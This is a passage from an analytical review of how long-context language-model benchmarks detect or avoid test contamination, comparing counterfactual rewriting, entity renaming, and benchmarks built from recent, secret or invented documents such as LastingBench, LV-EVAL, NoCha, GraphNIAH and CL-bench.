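| Her uncle | The model followed the edited text, whether or not it remembers the original |
| Her brother | The model remembered the original, guessed, or found a passage that the auditor forgot to edit |
| The housekeeper | The model misread the text |

Only "her brother" suggests that the model remembers the novel, but models that never saw the novel may also give that answer. If they do so 5% of the time, that rate is the baseline, and the auditor can attribute only the excess to exposure.

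Renaming characters, by contrast, can leave the correct answer unchanged. If Clara becomes Marian and nothing else changes, "her brother" is still correct. The new name removes a cue that might trigger a memory, so the auditor looks for a lower score. However, a model that recognizes the plot can still answer from memory, and a lower score can have several other causes.

### How LastingBench works

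*LastingBench* checks existing test items for signs of memorization and rewrites the ones it flags. The paper applies this method to four datasets from LongBench. Questions in HotpotQA, 2WikiMQA and MuSiQue require facts from several passages, while each question in MultiFieldQA has one document. Average context lengths range from 5,000 to 60,000 words or tokens, all shorter than a typical novel.

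Three checks look for what the developers call leakage:

1. Ask the question without the document. A correct answer counts as leakage.
2. Rephrase the question without changing its meaning and ask it with the document. A wrong answer counts as leakage.
3. Change the question so that it contradicts the original and ask it with the document. The original answer counts as leakage.

One positive check is enough to flag an item. To find the evidence for the item's answer, the system first has DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, answer the rephrased question step by step and quote the sentences it used. The system then combines the question, answer and reasoning into a search query and retrieves the most similar chunks of the document. The model tries to answer from those chunks alone, and the search repeats until the model succeeds.

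Finally, a language model proposes a plausible but wrong answer and rewrites the quoted sentences to support it, changing as little else as possible. It produces several versions, and the one selected by a perplexity-based formula replaces the original evidence in the document.

### What the three checks detect

Without any context, GPT-4o answered 41% of HotpotQA's questions, 35% of 2WikiMQA's and 27% of MuSiQue's. Like other closed-book scores, these combine memory of the test with general knowledge and guessing.

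The check with contradictory questions comes closest to the basic principle, because the old answer should now be wrong. On HotpotQA, Claude 3 Haiku still gave the old answer 40% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-4o and 13% for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest rates of the eight models tested, even though they had the highest closed-book scores on HotpotQA. If memory were the main cause, we would expect models with higher closed-book scores to give the old answer more often. Weaker models may have overlooked the change in the question.

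When the questions in 2WikiMQA were rephrased, four of nine models improved, three got worse and two did not change. Qwen3-8B fell from 0.83 to 0.50, which the developers interpret as a sign of memorization. Phi-4 rose from 0.63 to 0.80, and Claude 3 Haiku from 0.60 to 0.70. Memorizing the original wording cannot explain these gains, so rephrasing must also have changed the difficulty of the questions or the form of the answers.

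The scoring may have contributed. The paper describes these figures as exact-match scores, but Phi-4's score of 0.63 on the original questions came with an F1 score of 0.23. An exact match has an F1 of 1, so the average F1 cannot be lower than the share of exact matches. The scorer probably accepted any answer that contained the reference answer, which favours models that write long answers.

The check for rephrased questions also counts ordinary failure as leakage. As described in the paper's text, it flags a model that answers the original question correctly but fails the rephrased one. The published algorithm omits the first condition, so a model that has never seen the benchmark and answers 60% of the rephrased questions correctly would trigger the check on the other 40%.

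Restoring the missing condition would only partly help, because answers vary between runs. If a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly each time, it has a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) of getting the original right and the rephrased version wrong, even if the rewording makes no difference.

With DeepSeek-R1 as the detecting model, the procedure flagged 61% to 81% of each dataset. The paper does not report R1's scores, but those of the related DeepSeek-V3 roughly indicate how many flags could come from ordinary failure.

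| Dataset | Items flagged using R1 | Original questions V3 got wrong with the document |
|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMQA | 81% | 28% |
| HotpotQA | 71% | 28% |
| MuSiQue | 61% | 43% |
| MultiFieldQA | 77% | 64% |

For MultiFieldQA, ordinary failure could account for most of the flags. The percentages are therefore not estimates of how much of each dataset leaked.

### Choosing a rewrite by perplexity

To choose among the rewritten versions, *LastingBench* calculates

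score = PPL(q) − PPL(q | rewrite)

where PPL(q) is the perplexity of the question alone and PPL(q | rewrite) is its perplexity after the rewritten evidence. The system keeps the version with the highest score, which the developers say contradicts the model's knowledge most strongly.

The formula does the opposite of what the developers intend. PPL(q) is the same for every version, so the highest score goes to the rewrite that makes the question easiest to predict. Suppose the question has a perplexity of 20 alone, 8 after version A and 15 after version B. The scores are 12 and 5, so the system chooses A. If a stronger contradiction makes the question more surprising, as their reasoning implies, the system should have chosen B.

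Reversing the sign would not be enough, because the question does not contain the answer. "Who burned the letter?" is about equally predictable whether the uncle or the brother burns it in the preceding sentence. The formula probably favours rewrites that share words with the question. A better criterion would use the answers, for example by measuring how much each rewrite raises the probability of the new answer relative to the old one.

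### Scores after rewriting

The table gives exact-match scores before and after rewriting for five of the 11 models.

| Model | 2WikiMQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | MultiFieldQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.72 → 0.55 | 0.69 → 0.45 | 0.51 → 0.39 | 0.46 → 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.72 → 0.53 | 0.72 → 0.42 | 0.57 → 0.41 | 0.36 → 0.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.83 → 0.57 | 0.64 → 0.43 | 0.28 → 0.33 | 0.40 → 0.33 |
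| Phi-4 | 0.63 → 0.60 | 0.57 → 0.38 | 0.23 → 0.21 | 0.34 → 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.49 → 0.45 | 0.60 → 0.41 | 0.23 → 0.33 | 0.41 → 0.36 |

All 11 models did worse on HotpotQA. On MuSiQue, five did worse, five did better and one stayed the same. Removing the benefit of memory cannot raise a score, so the rewriting must have made some MuSiQue questions easier, perhaps by stating the evidence more directly.

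The developers attribute the drops to memorized test data, but there are at least two other explanations. First, HotpotQA's facts come from Wikipedia, so a model may know the old answer from general knowledge without having seen the benchmark. The paper's illustration replaces "Dubai" with "Mars", and a model might reject an answer like that because it is implausible. Second, the rewritten items may be harder or faulty, for example because the document now contains both the old fact and the new one.

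Counting how many wrong answers matched the old answers would help separate these explanations. Many matches would point to memory, world knowledge or an incomplete edit, while varied wrong answers would suggest a harder task. The paper does not report this count for the rewritten documents.

The paper compares counterfactual rewriting with random rewriting, in which a model picks a random alternative answer and changes the evidence to match. On HotpotQA, ten models averaged 0.60 on the original questions, 0.45 after random rewriting and 0.41 after counterfactual rewriting. Random rewriting alone therefore produced about three-quarters of the drop. The developers attribute the remaining difference to their method's better resistance to cheating, but it could equally mean that their rewrites are more confusing.

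Random rewriting cannot settle the question because it also changes the correct answer, so a memorized answer is wrong in both versions. The missing comparison is an edit of the same size that leaves the correct answer unchanged, which would show how much of the drop comes from rewriting alone.

The developers also argue that models will be less likely to memorize the revised data. They fine-tuned four models on the original and revised versions of 2WikiMQA and found a higher training loss on the revised one. We would expect a higher loss on text that contradicts what a model has already learned, but the model can still learn that text. Once a model developer trains on the revised benchmark, the new answers have leaked just as the old ones did.

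### Replacing names and phrases

Earlier long-context benchmarks used simpler edits. For its novel-based tasks, *∞Bench* replaced prominent entities, such as the main characters' names, with unrelated ones in the texts, questions, and answers. Annotators left some new or little-known novels unaltered because models could not identify them. The inputs for the open-ended English questions averaged 192,600 tokens, which puts them among the longest texts on which anyone has tried renaming. But the paper gives no scores for the novels with their original names, so we don't know how much difference the new names made. GPT-4 Turbo still identified the books when Karpinska and colleagues showed it excerpts from the renamed versions.

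*XL$^2$Bench* (2024) had language models extract names, places and times from each chapter or section, generate substitutes and apply them throughout the novel and its tasks. It also translated novels between Chinese and English, which prevents a model from relying on memorized wording but leaves the plot unchanged.

*WHODUNIT* (2025) includes a version of its detective stories in which the characters swap names. If the murderer's name now belongs to an innocent character, a model that has memorized only the name will give the wrong answer. Other versions use names from *Harry Potter* or the names of film stars. These names have their own associations, so a lower score on these versions is harder to interpret.

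The most detailed measurements come from *LV-EVAL* (Yuan, Ning and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with inputs of 16,000 to 256,000 words. In six of its 11 datasets, annotators chose keywords and phrases, wrote substitutes for them, and made the replacements throughout the documents, questions and answers. They then checked for conflicts and revised the substitutions to fix them. They were told to avoid synonyms as substitutes and to prefer words that have no synonyms, since it is hard to find every other way of expressing the same thing. The 1,924 replacement rules took about 19 working days in total.

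The table gives scores before and after replacement on 124 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMQA.

| Model | No documents | 16,000 words | 256,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-200K | 16.1 → 6.1 | 30.7 → 23.8 | 8.5 → 3.8 |
| ChatGLM3-6B-32K | 12.2 → 5.0 | 28.5 → 21.3 | 10.7 → 6.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.5 → 2.4 | 6.5 → 4.1 | 1.6 → 0.9 |

Replacement cut Yi's and ChatGLM3's scores without the documents by well over half. It also lowered their scores with the documents, by 22% for Yi and 25% for ChatGLM3 at 16,000 words, and by 55% and 43% at 256,000. On the original questions, all three models did worse with 256,000 words of documents than with none. One simple explanation is that the models found less of the evidence in longer inputs, so more of their remaining score came from what they already knew.

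Not every change in score should be attributed to leaked test items. For one English and one Chinese task, Yuan and colleagues wrote their own fact and question and hid the fact at 200 positions in long books. The models are very unlikely to have trained on these questions. Yet replacing keywords cut LongChat-7B's score on the English task from 65.5 to 42.3 at 16,000 words. On the Chinese task, ChatGLM3's score rose from 63.2 to 91.8 at 16,000 words and fell from 58.2 to 8.5 at 256,000. World knowledge or sensitivity to wording can evidently cause large changes in either direction.

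Yuan and colleagues also saw models identify an altered fact but still give the real-world answer, although the prompt instructed them to use only the context. They consider this a failure to follow instructions. Such an answer comes from the model's own knowledge, but it does not show that the model failed to read the text or had seen the benchmark.

### Lower scores after renaming

Language models were sensitive to names well before current concerns about long-context contamination. *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming* (2021) tested three model architectures on five datasets and found that models consistently made more errors after entities were renamed. Models with similar accuracy on the original text differed a lot in how much their accuracy dropped. The paper attributes the errors to models relying too heavily on information tied to particular names,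 which can happen without any exposure to the test.

*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) shows how much a supposedly harmless edit can affect scores. The benchmark asks multiple-choice questions about short scenes containing mock politeness. Its developers replaced the characters' names with two sets of pseudonyms but kept their ranks, relationships and dialogue. They checked that the meaning had not changed and excluded 17 of the 525 items because they had unresolved problems or depended on a name. Four models still lost between 3.5 and 9.7 percentage points on average, although a model trained for the task kept its overall accuracy. An auditor who saw such a drop on a benchmark of novels could easily mistake it for proof of contamination.

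*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini et al., 2026) is the most careful comparison of real and invented details. It uses the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, with 12 questions about each, and ten versions of each introduction in which invented names, numbers and dates replace the real ones. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacements, all nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 points lower on the invented versions. On reasoning questions whose answers stayed the same, the differences in score ranged from a drop of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5, and only three models had a statistically significant drop.

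The old answer accounted for only 1.0% to 3.2% of the models' wrong answers to the reasoning questions. An auditor who looked only for old answers would therefore have found almost nothing, even though familiar material raised every model's score. Familiarity may help a model connect facts or keep track of who is who, as Karpinska and colleagues' objection to closed-book tests suggests. But the researchers had also replaced the names in the questions, which removed the most obvious cues to the old answers. Old answers may be more common when only one fact in a document has changed.

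The questions were new, so the results concern familiarity with the topics, not leaked test items. The documents also averaged only about 2,300 characters, less than two pages of a novel.

*STAGE* (2026) comes much closer to long-context length, with 151 film screenplays averaging about 30,000 words. Each has a copy in which pseudonyms replace names specific to the work. On questions that require evidence from several scenes, withholding the screenplay lowered models' scores by 41.7 to 51.6 points, while renaming had small and uncertain effects. In the main experiments, retrieval systems chose the scenes for the models, so the experiments did not test reading the full text at once.

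A small effect from renaming could mean that the models relied little on memory, or that they recognized the films anyway. The developers warn that distinctive content can still reveal the work and that their paired scores do not estimate contamination. By contrast, *ACTOR* (2026), which tests how well models play literary characters, found that supplying book titles and character names made every model more accurate.

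*On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) found no significant correlation between the drop in performance from renaming entities and either input length or the number of entities. Two of its benchmarks had long inputs with many entities, but only one showed a large drop. The kind of task probably matters more, so an auditor cannot apply a standard correction based on text length.

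### Keeping a long document consistent

Changing a fact in a short passage may mean editing one sentence, but in a novel the same fact can appear throughout. Suppose an edit makes Clara's uncle burn her letter, when in the original her brother did. A later confession has to change, and so does the scene in which their mother forgives her son. A servant may have seen "the young master" by the fire, and another chapter may place the uncle abroad that night. Searching for "brother" or "letter" could miss all of these passages, since none of them needs to contain either word.

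LastingBench's search does not address this problem, because it checks whether the retrieved chunks are enough to answer the question, but not whether the remaining text still supports the old answer. In a novel, the system might rewrite the burning scene and leave the confession untouched. A model that then gives the old answer, "her brother", may have read the document more thoroughly than one that gives the new answer, "her uncle". An auditor can check for this by deleting the rewritten passages and asking a careful reader who does not know the book to try to work out the old answer from the rest.

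Renaming has similar difficulties. *Strategies for Structuring Story Generation* (2019) gives the example of "Bilbo Baggins", "he" and "the hobbit", which can all refer to the same character, though a search for the name finds only the first. If the new character has a different gender, the pronouns must change too, and in dialogue it may be unclear whom a pronoun refers to. The order of substitutions also matters. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) used 83 rules to rename entities in *Harry Potter* texts and applied the longest names first, because replacing "Hermione" first would break up "Hermione Granger" before the rule for the full name could apply.

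Numbers and dates also depend on one another. Tighidet and colleagues wrote rules to keep events in order, make the parts of a total add up, and prevent impossible values such as a person living to 800. An AI agent drafted the annotations, questions and answers, but people had to correct almost half of the question-answer pairs. The process took about two hours per document. At the same rate per character, a 100,000-token novel would take roughly 350 hours. This estimate is rough because it includes time spent writing questions but leaves out the extra work of handling connections between distant chapters, which a short introduction lacks.

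Incomplete editing can lower scores. When Tighidet and colleagues replaced entities, accuracy fell as the share replaced rose towards 50%, then partly recovered as they replaced the rest. The models did worse on a mixture of real and invented facts than on a fully invented text. A novel that keeps some of its old facts could confuse models in the same way, and an auditor might mistake the drop for a sign that the model had memorized the original.

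Even perfect renaming may not hide a famous plot. A novel about a governess who falls in love with her employer and learns on her wedding day that his wife is locked in the attic is recognizably *Jane Eyre*, whatever the characters' names. *ANIMASK* (2026) tested whether models could identify each story from its first 300 words, and ran four other checks for memorization. An auditor could run these checks on a renamed novel, using several passages as well as the opening. If models can still identify the book, more of the plot has to change, which makes the edited novel more like an invented document.

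### What a clean experiment would need

The experiment would again compare two copies of a model, only one of which was trained on the document. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) introduced this kind of comparison for training texts in general. Its experiments, according to *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), used 400 models trained on different subsets of the data, so that each text was in the training data of some models but not others.

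To study edits, researchers would also need two altered versions of each document. One would change the correct answer. The other would rewrite the same number of sentences in the same places without changing the answer. The illustrative results below show why both versions matter.

| Accuracy | Original document | Harmless edit | Edit that changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that had not seen the novel | 60% | 57% | 52% |
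| Model that had seen the novel | 70% | 66% | 50% |

Exposure explains about 11 of the 20 points that the exposed model loses between the original and counterfactual documents. The harmless edit alone lowers this model's score by 4 points. Changing the answer lowers it by another 16, but the same change lowers the unexposed model's score by 5, perhaps because the new plot is less natural. An auditor who tested only the exposed model on the original and counterfactual documents might attribute all 20 points to memory.

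The researchers should also record how often each model gives the old answer. The unexposed model's rate would show how often guesses and leftover clues lead to that answer. They could train one copy of the model on the novels and another on the questions and answers to distinguish source exposure from item exposure. A recognition check would show whether the edited books were still identifiable.

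Existing studies each have some of these features, but none has all of them.

| Study | Typical document | Edit that keeps the answer | Edit that changes the answer | Unexposed control models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LastingBench* | Averages of 5,000 to 60,000 words or tokens | No | Yes | No |
| Tighidet and colleagues | About 2,300 characters | Yes, for some questions | Yes | No |
| *STAGE* | About 30,000 words | Yes | No | No |
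| *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* | Short scenes | Yes | No | No |
| *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* | Training texts, unedited | No | No | Yes |

If a closed model is tested on a recent novel, a model released before the novel was published could serve as the control. But an older model is usually worse at reading comprehension, and may handle the edited text worse for that reason alone.

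## Benchmarks built from new, private or invented documents

A model may recognize a famous novel even after benchmark builders have carefully edited it. Builders can avoid this problem by using material the model is unlikely to have seen. They can use documents newer than the model, keep the questions secret, or invent the documents. An auditor then examines how the builders made the benchmark instead of looking for traces of it in the model. These approaches block different kinds of exposure, and none works indefinitely.

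### Writing tasks from recent papers

*AcademicEval* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) turns recent arXiv papers into four writing tasks. The model receives a paper with one part removed and has to write the missing title, abstract, introduction or related-work section. The original text serves as the reference answer, so nobody has to write questions or label data. For the related-work task, the model also receives the titles and abstracts of the papers the section cites.

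The inputs average about 8,000 to 10,000 tokens for the first three tasks and 34,000 for related work. Adding other papers as worked examples can extend them to 72,000. The researchers did not test the longest versions because most of their models could not accept inputs that long, and no model processed more than about 34,000 tokens at once.

The test papers date from June and July 2024, after the release of all five models in the study. On the shortest inputs, the best BERTScores, which measure similarity on a scale of 0 to 100, were 74.2 for titles, 62.5 for abstracts, 55.8 for introductions and 58.5 for related work. Worked examples rarely helped. Llama 3 70B, which could read only 8,000 tokens, often matched or beat models with longer context windows when a search tool selected the relevant passages.

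A language model acting as judge preferred Llama 3's related-work sections to the published ones in 91.9% of cases, although their BERTScore was only 56.2. A benchmark built from fresh documents can therefore still produce scores that are hard to interpret.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version of the closed-book test by giving two models only a paper's title and asking for the abstract. Llama 3's ROUGE-L score, which measures overlapping word sequences, fell from 25.0 with the supplied text to 18.8 from the title alone. They take the drop as evidence that the models relied on the text. The 18.8 is also a useful baseline, because Llama 3 could not have trained on these papers. If a newer model of similar ability scored much higher from the title alone, an auditor would have reason to suspect that it had trained on them.

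In this benchmark, the reference answer is part of the document, so a model that trained on the complete paper also trained on the answer. Abstracts are especially likely to appear in training data because many websites copy them.

The researchers propose updating the benchmark monthly or quarterly to keep it fresh. A program would look for new papers by known authors, add their active co-authors, and remove old papers and inactive authors.

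### Questions from recent citation links

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, the model has to find a fact hidden in a long, mostly irrelevant text. In *GraphNIAH*, Tran and Saparov (2026) built a harder version from citations between papers dated 1 April 2026 or later. If papers A and C both cite paper B, they are connected through B. The model has to decide whether two papers are connected, choose which of several papers is connected to a given one, or count all the papers connected to it.

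For each question, a program samples separate groups of 100 to 250 papers from Semantic Scholar, a database of papers and citations. It writes out the papers' details, with reference lists that name only papers in the same group, and calculates the answer. Dead ends of the same length branch off each chain between two papers, so the model must choose between paths. The program then adds filler until the input reaches about 200,000, 500,000 or 922,000 tokens.

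Tran and Saparov tested eight models from the GPT-5.6, Gemini 3 and Qwen3.5 families. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 83% to 87% of questions correctly for chains of up to 16 papers and 59% for chains of 32. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 75% for chains of eight papers to 54% for chains of 32. Four of the eight models answered no counting questions correctly. Input length mattered less than chain length. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 71%, 64% and 60% at the three input lengths, but the differences were not statistically significant. Each setting had at most 100 questions.

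The design gives some protection even if a model has seen the papers. Two papers with a real citation link can be unconnected in the sample, so a model that had memorized every paper would still need to read the input to learn which links the program included. But memory could help it follow the real links in a chain, and it might guess that two papers on similar subjects are connected. Tran and Saparov suggest using counting questions as a safeguard, because the model has to find every connected paper to answer them.

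Producing a new edition requires no human annotation, but it takes time because newly published papers need months to accumulate citation links. A chain of 32 papers and its dead ends together use 94 recent papers linked by citations. Tran and Saparov used a database release from 6 October 2026, six months after their starting date.

### When a recent date is not enough

Choosing documents from after the training cutoff works only if the auditor knows the cutoff. Some developers do not publish one, and a published date may cover only pretraining. Suppose a developer pretrains a model on data up to March 2026, publishes that date as the cutoff, and then fine-tunes the model in August on newer scientific papers. GraphNIAH's papers would be newer than the published cutoff, but the model could still have trained on some of them.

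The model's release date is a safer limit, because the released weights cannot contain text written later. But the developer may update a model without changing its name, and a model with web search can look up the document during the test.

A document's publication date in the database can also be misleading because, as Tran and Saparov acknowledge, a preprint may have been public earlier. An article dated May 2026 could have appeared as a preprint a year before with nearly the same text and references.

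A new document may still contain information that was in a model's training data. A paper's related-work section mostly describes earlier papers, so a model trained on those papers could write much of it without seeing the new one. A new novel may be a sequel. *Ruthless Vows*, one of the 2023 novels in the NoCha benchmark, continues the story of *Divine Rivals*, so a model trained on the first book would already have information about the main characters and their history.

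### Secret claims about recent novels

NoCha, the set of true and false claims that Karpinska and colleagues used to compare genres, covers mostly recent books and keeps its test questions secret. The researchers asked 23 readers to write claims about novels they had already read, so that they didn't have to pay anyone to spend eight to ten hours reading each book. The readers wrote 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books, of which 33 came out in 2023, 30 in 2024, and four are classics. The books average about 127,000 tokens, and the longest has 336,000.

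The two claims in a pair concern the same event or character. For the novel about Clara's letter, they might be "Clara's brother burned the letter" and "Clara's uncle burned the letter". The model sees the whole book with one claim at a time. It earns credit only if it judges both correctly, so random guessing scores 25%. A model that always answered "true" would get half the claims right but no pairs.

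The scoring rule makes a large difference. GPT-4o judged 76.7% of individual claims correctly, but it judged both claims correctly in only 55.8% of pairs. Other readers of six of the books judged 152 claims and agreed with the original labels on 148.

The table shows pair accuracy for the six commercial models, with and without the classics. Subtracting the published counts gives the results in the last column.

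| Model | All books | Without the classics | Classics only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 55.3% | 11 of 15 pairs |
| Claude 3 Opus | 49.4% | 49.4% | 24 of 48 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48.1% | 48.1% | 23 of 48 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.0% | 42.0% | 11 of 48 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.2% | 39.5% | 10 of 15 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 34.2% | 34.5% | 15 of 48 |

Removing the classics barely changes the scores, but they supply so few of the pairs that this doesn't show exposure has no effect. The two GPT models did better on *The Great Gatsby*, the only classic that fit in their context windows, but 15 pairs are too few to show that memory helped. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost certainly trained on the classics but did much worse on them than on the new books, perhaps because the claims about the classics were harder for that model.

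The results by publication year are just as unclear. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored lower on books from 2024 than on those from 2023, while the other four models scored higher.

### What secrecy costs

Karpinska and colleagues keep the claims about the copyrighted books private because of copyright and to stop developers from training on them. They released only a sample based on the classics, so anyone who wants a score for a new model depends on them to run the test.

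Outsiders also can't fully check the results. The paper's text gives GPT-4o's score without the classics as 55.1%, but a table lists 333 correct pairs out of 602, which is 55.3%. Readers can catch that discrepancy because the counts are public, but nobody outside the project can check whether a particular claim is ambiguous or whether one model received unusually easy books.

The secrecy is also incomplete, because to test a commercial model, the researchers have to send the book and the claims to the company that runs it and rely on the company not to train on them. The two Gemini models also refused about 48% of requests, probably because the prompts contained copyrighted books. Partly because of these refusals, all six commercial models had only 354 pairs in common.

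As with NovelQA, secrecy protects only against item exposure. A model trained in 2025 or later may have seen the 2023 and 2024 novels themselves, so the researchers have to keep adding new ones. A later version of the leaderboard, on the mirror site Genie Lamp's *A Novel Challenge for long-context language models*, lists 164 pairs added from 13 more books in November 2024.

NoCha was fairly cheap to build. The annotation cost $3,330, and two of the researchers each spent about 160 hours working with the annotators. Running the commercial models cost about $8,000.

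### Invented contexts

CL-bench, by Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), tests whether a model can learn something new from a supplied text and apply it. In one kind of task, the model reads the laws and past cases of a fictional country and decides a new case. In another, it uses the manual for a fictional drone delivery system to plan a flight. The benchmark has 1,899 tasks based on 500 texts.

Experts invented some of the contexts entirely, altered real material for others, and took the rest from specialized or very recent sources. The altered texts have the same problems as other edited documents. The specialized sources may already be on the web, and a model may have trained on them even if they are obscure.

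Experts spent about 20 hours writing each context with its tasks and grading criteria, or 10,000 hours for the whole benchmark. At the $18 to $30 an hour that NoCha's annotators earned, that would cost $180,000 to $300,000, and specialists probably cost more. The inputs average only 10,400 tokens, with a maximum of 65,000. If the work grew in proportion to length, a 100,000-token context would take nearly 200 hours. It might well take longer, because the writers would have to keep an invented world consistent over that length.

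A task counts as solved only if the answer meets all its criteria, which average 16.6 per task. GPT-5.1 did best of the ten models Dou and colleagues tested, solving 23.7% of the tasks. It solved 0.9% of a random sample of 1,000 tasks when given them without their contexts.

This is strong evidence that a model cannot solve the tasks from memory, but the strict scoring can hide partial knowledge. In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that, given the contexts, GPT-5.1 met 76.0% of the criteria but solved only 22.6% of the tasks. A model without the contexts could also meet many criteria while solving almost no tasks. Dou and colleagues could have measured this by reporting the share of criteria that GPT-5.1 met without the contexts.

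Much of CL-bench tests whether models follow rules in the supplied text. Zhong and colleagues classified 55.4% of the criteria as tests of local rules, such as a required format or a mandatory check, and 22.6% as tests of the answer's content. The rest were ambiguous. They raised GPT-5.1's score to 28.1% by having it list the rules, write an answer, check the answer against the list and fix any violations. A model trained on similar tasks could learn to look for such rules and score higher without seeing any CL-bench material.

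Invented documents also stop protecting a benchmark from contamination once its builders publish them. CL-bench's data is public, so any model trained since its release may have seen the contexts, tasks and grading criteria. A benchmark's builders have access even before release, and Tencent's Hunyuan team, which helped create CL-bench, tested its own model, HY 2.0, on it. The researchers state that they finished the data after HY 2.0's release, which would rule out a leak into that model but not into its successors.

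### Generated retrieval tests

A program can easily generate simple test items. RULER, a widely used benchmark from 2024, extends the needle-in-a-haystack test with several kinds of hidden facts and tasks that combine them. A basic item might hide the sentence "Clara's access code is 48213" in a long text and ask for the code. If the program picks a new random five-digit number each time, a memorized answer would be right about once in 90,000 attempts.

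A model can still learn the task when the numbers are new. After training on thousands of similar items, it may become very good at noticing a sentence that doesn't belong and copying a number from it. No test items leaked, so this isn't contamination, but the score would be weaker evidence that the model can understand a novel.

Karpinska and colleagues compared RULER scores at 128,000 tokens with results on NoCha. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 94.4% on RULER and 48.1% on NoCha. Command R scored 76.0% on RULER and 19.6% on NoCha, which is below chance. Familiarity with RULER's format could explain part of the gap, but NoCha is also much harder. Nearly half of the NoCha pairs in a sample required reasoning over the whole book, and even a fact stated in one sentence is harder to spot when it is part of the story.

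GraphNIAH shows more clearly how much format can matter. Tran and Saparov gave their multiple-choice questions a fifth option, which stated that none of the papers was connected. This option was never correct. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy dropped from 68% to 14%, and that of the smallest Qwen3.5 model in the study from 72% to 15%. Both models usually chose the new option. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at 97%.

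A generated test may still surround its new content with old text. GraphNIAH's filler includes Linux source code, Paul Graham's essays, Wikipedia passages and old Project Gutenberg books from the PG-19 collection. Familiar filler could make a hidden fact easier to notice. Tran and Saparov compared these fillers with groups of recent papers, using three models and 100 questions for each type of filler. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no significant difference between any two types. However, samples this small could easily miss a true difference of ten percentage points.

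Old material matters more when the answer depends on it, as when Claude Opus 4.6 answered Oolong's questions from memory. An auditor should therefore check the source of every part of a generated item, including any labels the program uses to calculate the answer.

### Comparing the approaches

| Approach | Source exposure | Item exposure | Familiarity with the format | Realism | Comparability over time |
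|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent papers (AcademicEval, GraphNIAH) | Unlikely if the papers are newer than the model's release | Unlikely until a model trains on the published edition | Possible | Real papers, though GraphNIAH's questions are artificial | Poor unless older models also take each new edition |
| Secret claims about recent novels (NoCha) | Unlikely at first, but likelier for each new generation of models | Unlikely while the claims stay secret | Possible, since a sample is public | High | Good for a fixed set of claims, until models train on the books |
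| Invented or altered contexts (CL-bench) | Unlikely for invented texts before release, possible afterwards | Unlikely before release, possible afterwards | Possible | Practical tasks in partly fictional settings | Good until models train on the public data |
| Generated retrieval tests (RULER) | Likely for old filler | Very unlikely with fresh items | Likely | Low | Good if the settings stay fixed |

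Regular updates make it harder to compare models over time. Suppose an older model scores 60% on a spring edition and a newer one scores 66% on an autumn edition. If the autumn questions are ten points easier, the older model is better. The benchmark's builders can resolve this by giving the autumn edition to both models, provided its documents are newer than both. Giving the spring edition to the newer model is less safe, because that model may have trained on it. The builders also cannot run the comparison if the developer has withdrawn the older model.

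GraphNIAH's editions are easier to compare because they can all use the same chain length, group size and input length. AcademicEval allows less control, since its papers and their subjects change with each update. NoCha can add new novels while still reporting results on the original set, but readers write different claims for each book, so the two sets may differ in difficulty.

GraphNIAH is the most current of these benchmarks. It uses papers from April 2026 onwards and has published results for eight recent models. CL-bench is also still in use, and Zhong and colleagues ran it on Qwen3.5-27B, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro in a 2026 study. The developers of those models could have trained on different amounts of newly published data, so the date of each model matters when comparing scores.

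AcademicEval has a procedure for staying current, but its main results cover papers from mid-2024 and even older models. Anyone testing a 2026 model would need a new edition. NoCha's last confirmed expansion was in November 2024, and its use on 2026 models is unconfirmed. RULER needs less upkeep because anyone can generate new items, but its users still have to replace old filler text and consider whether a model has trained on the same kind of task.
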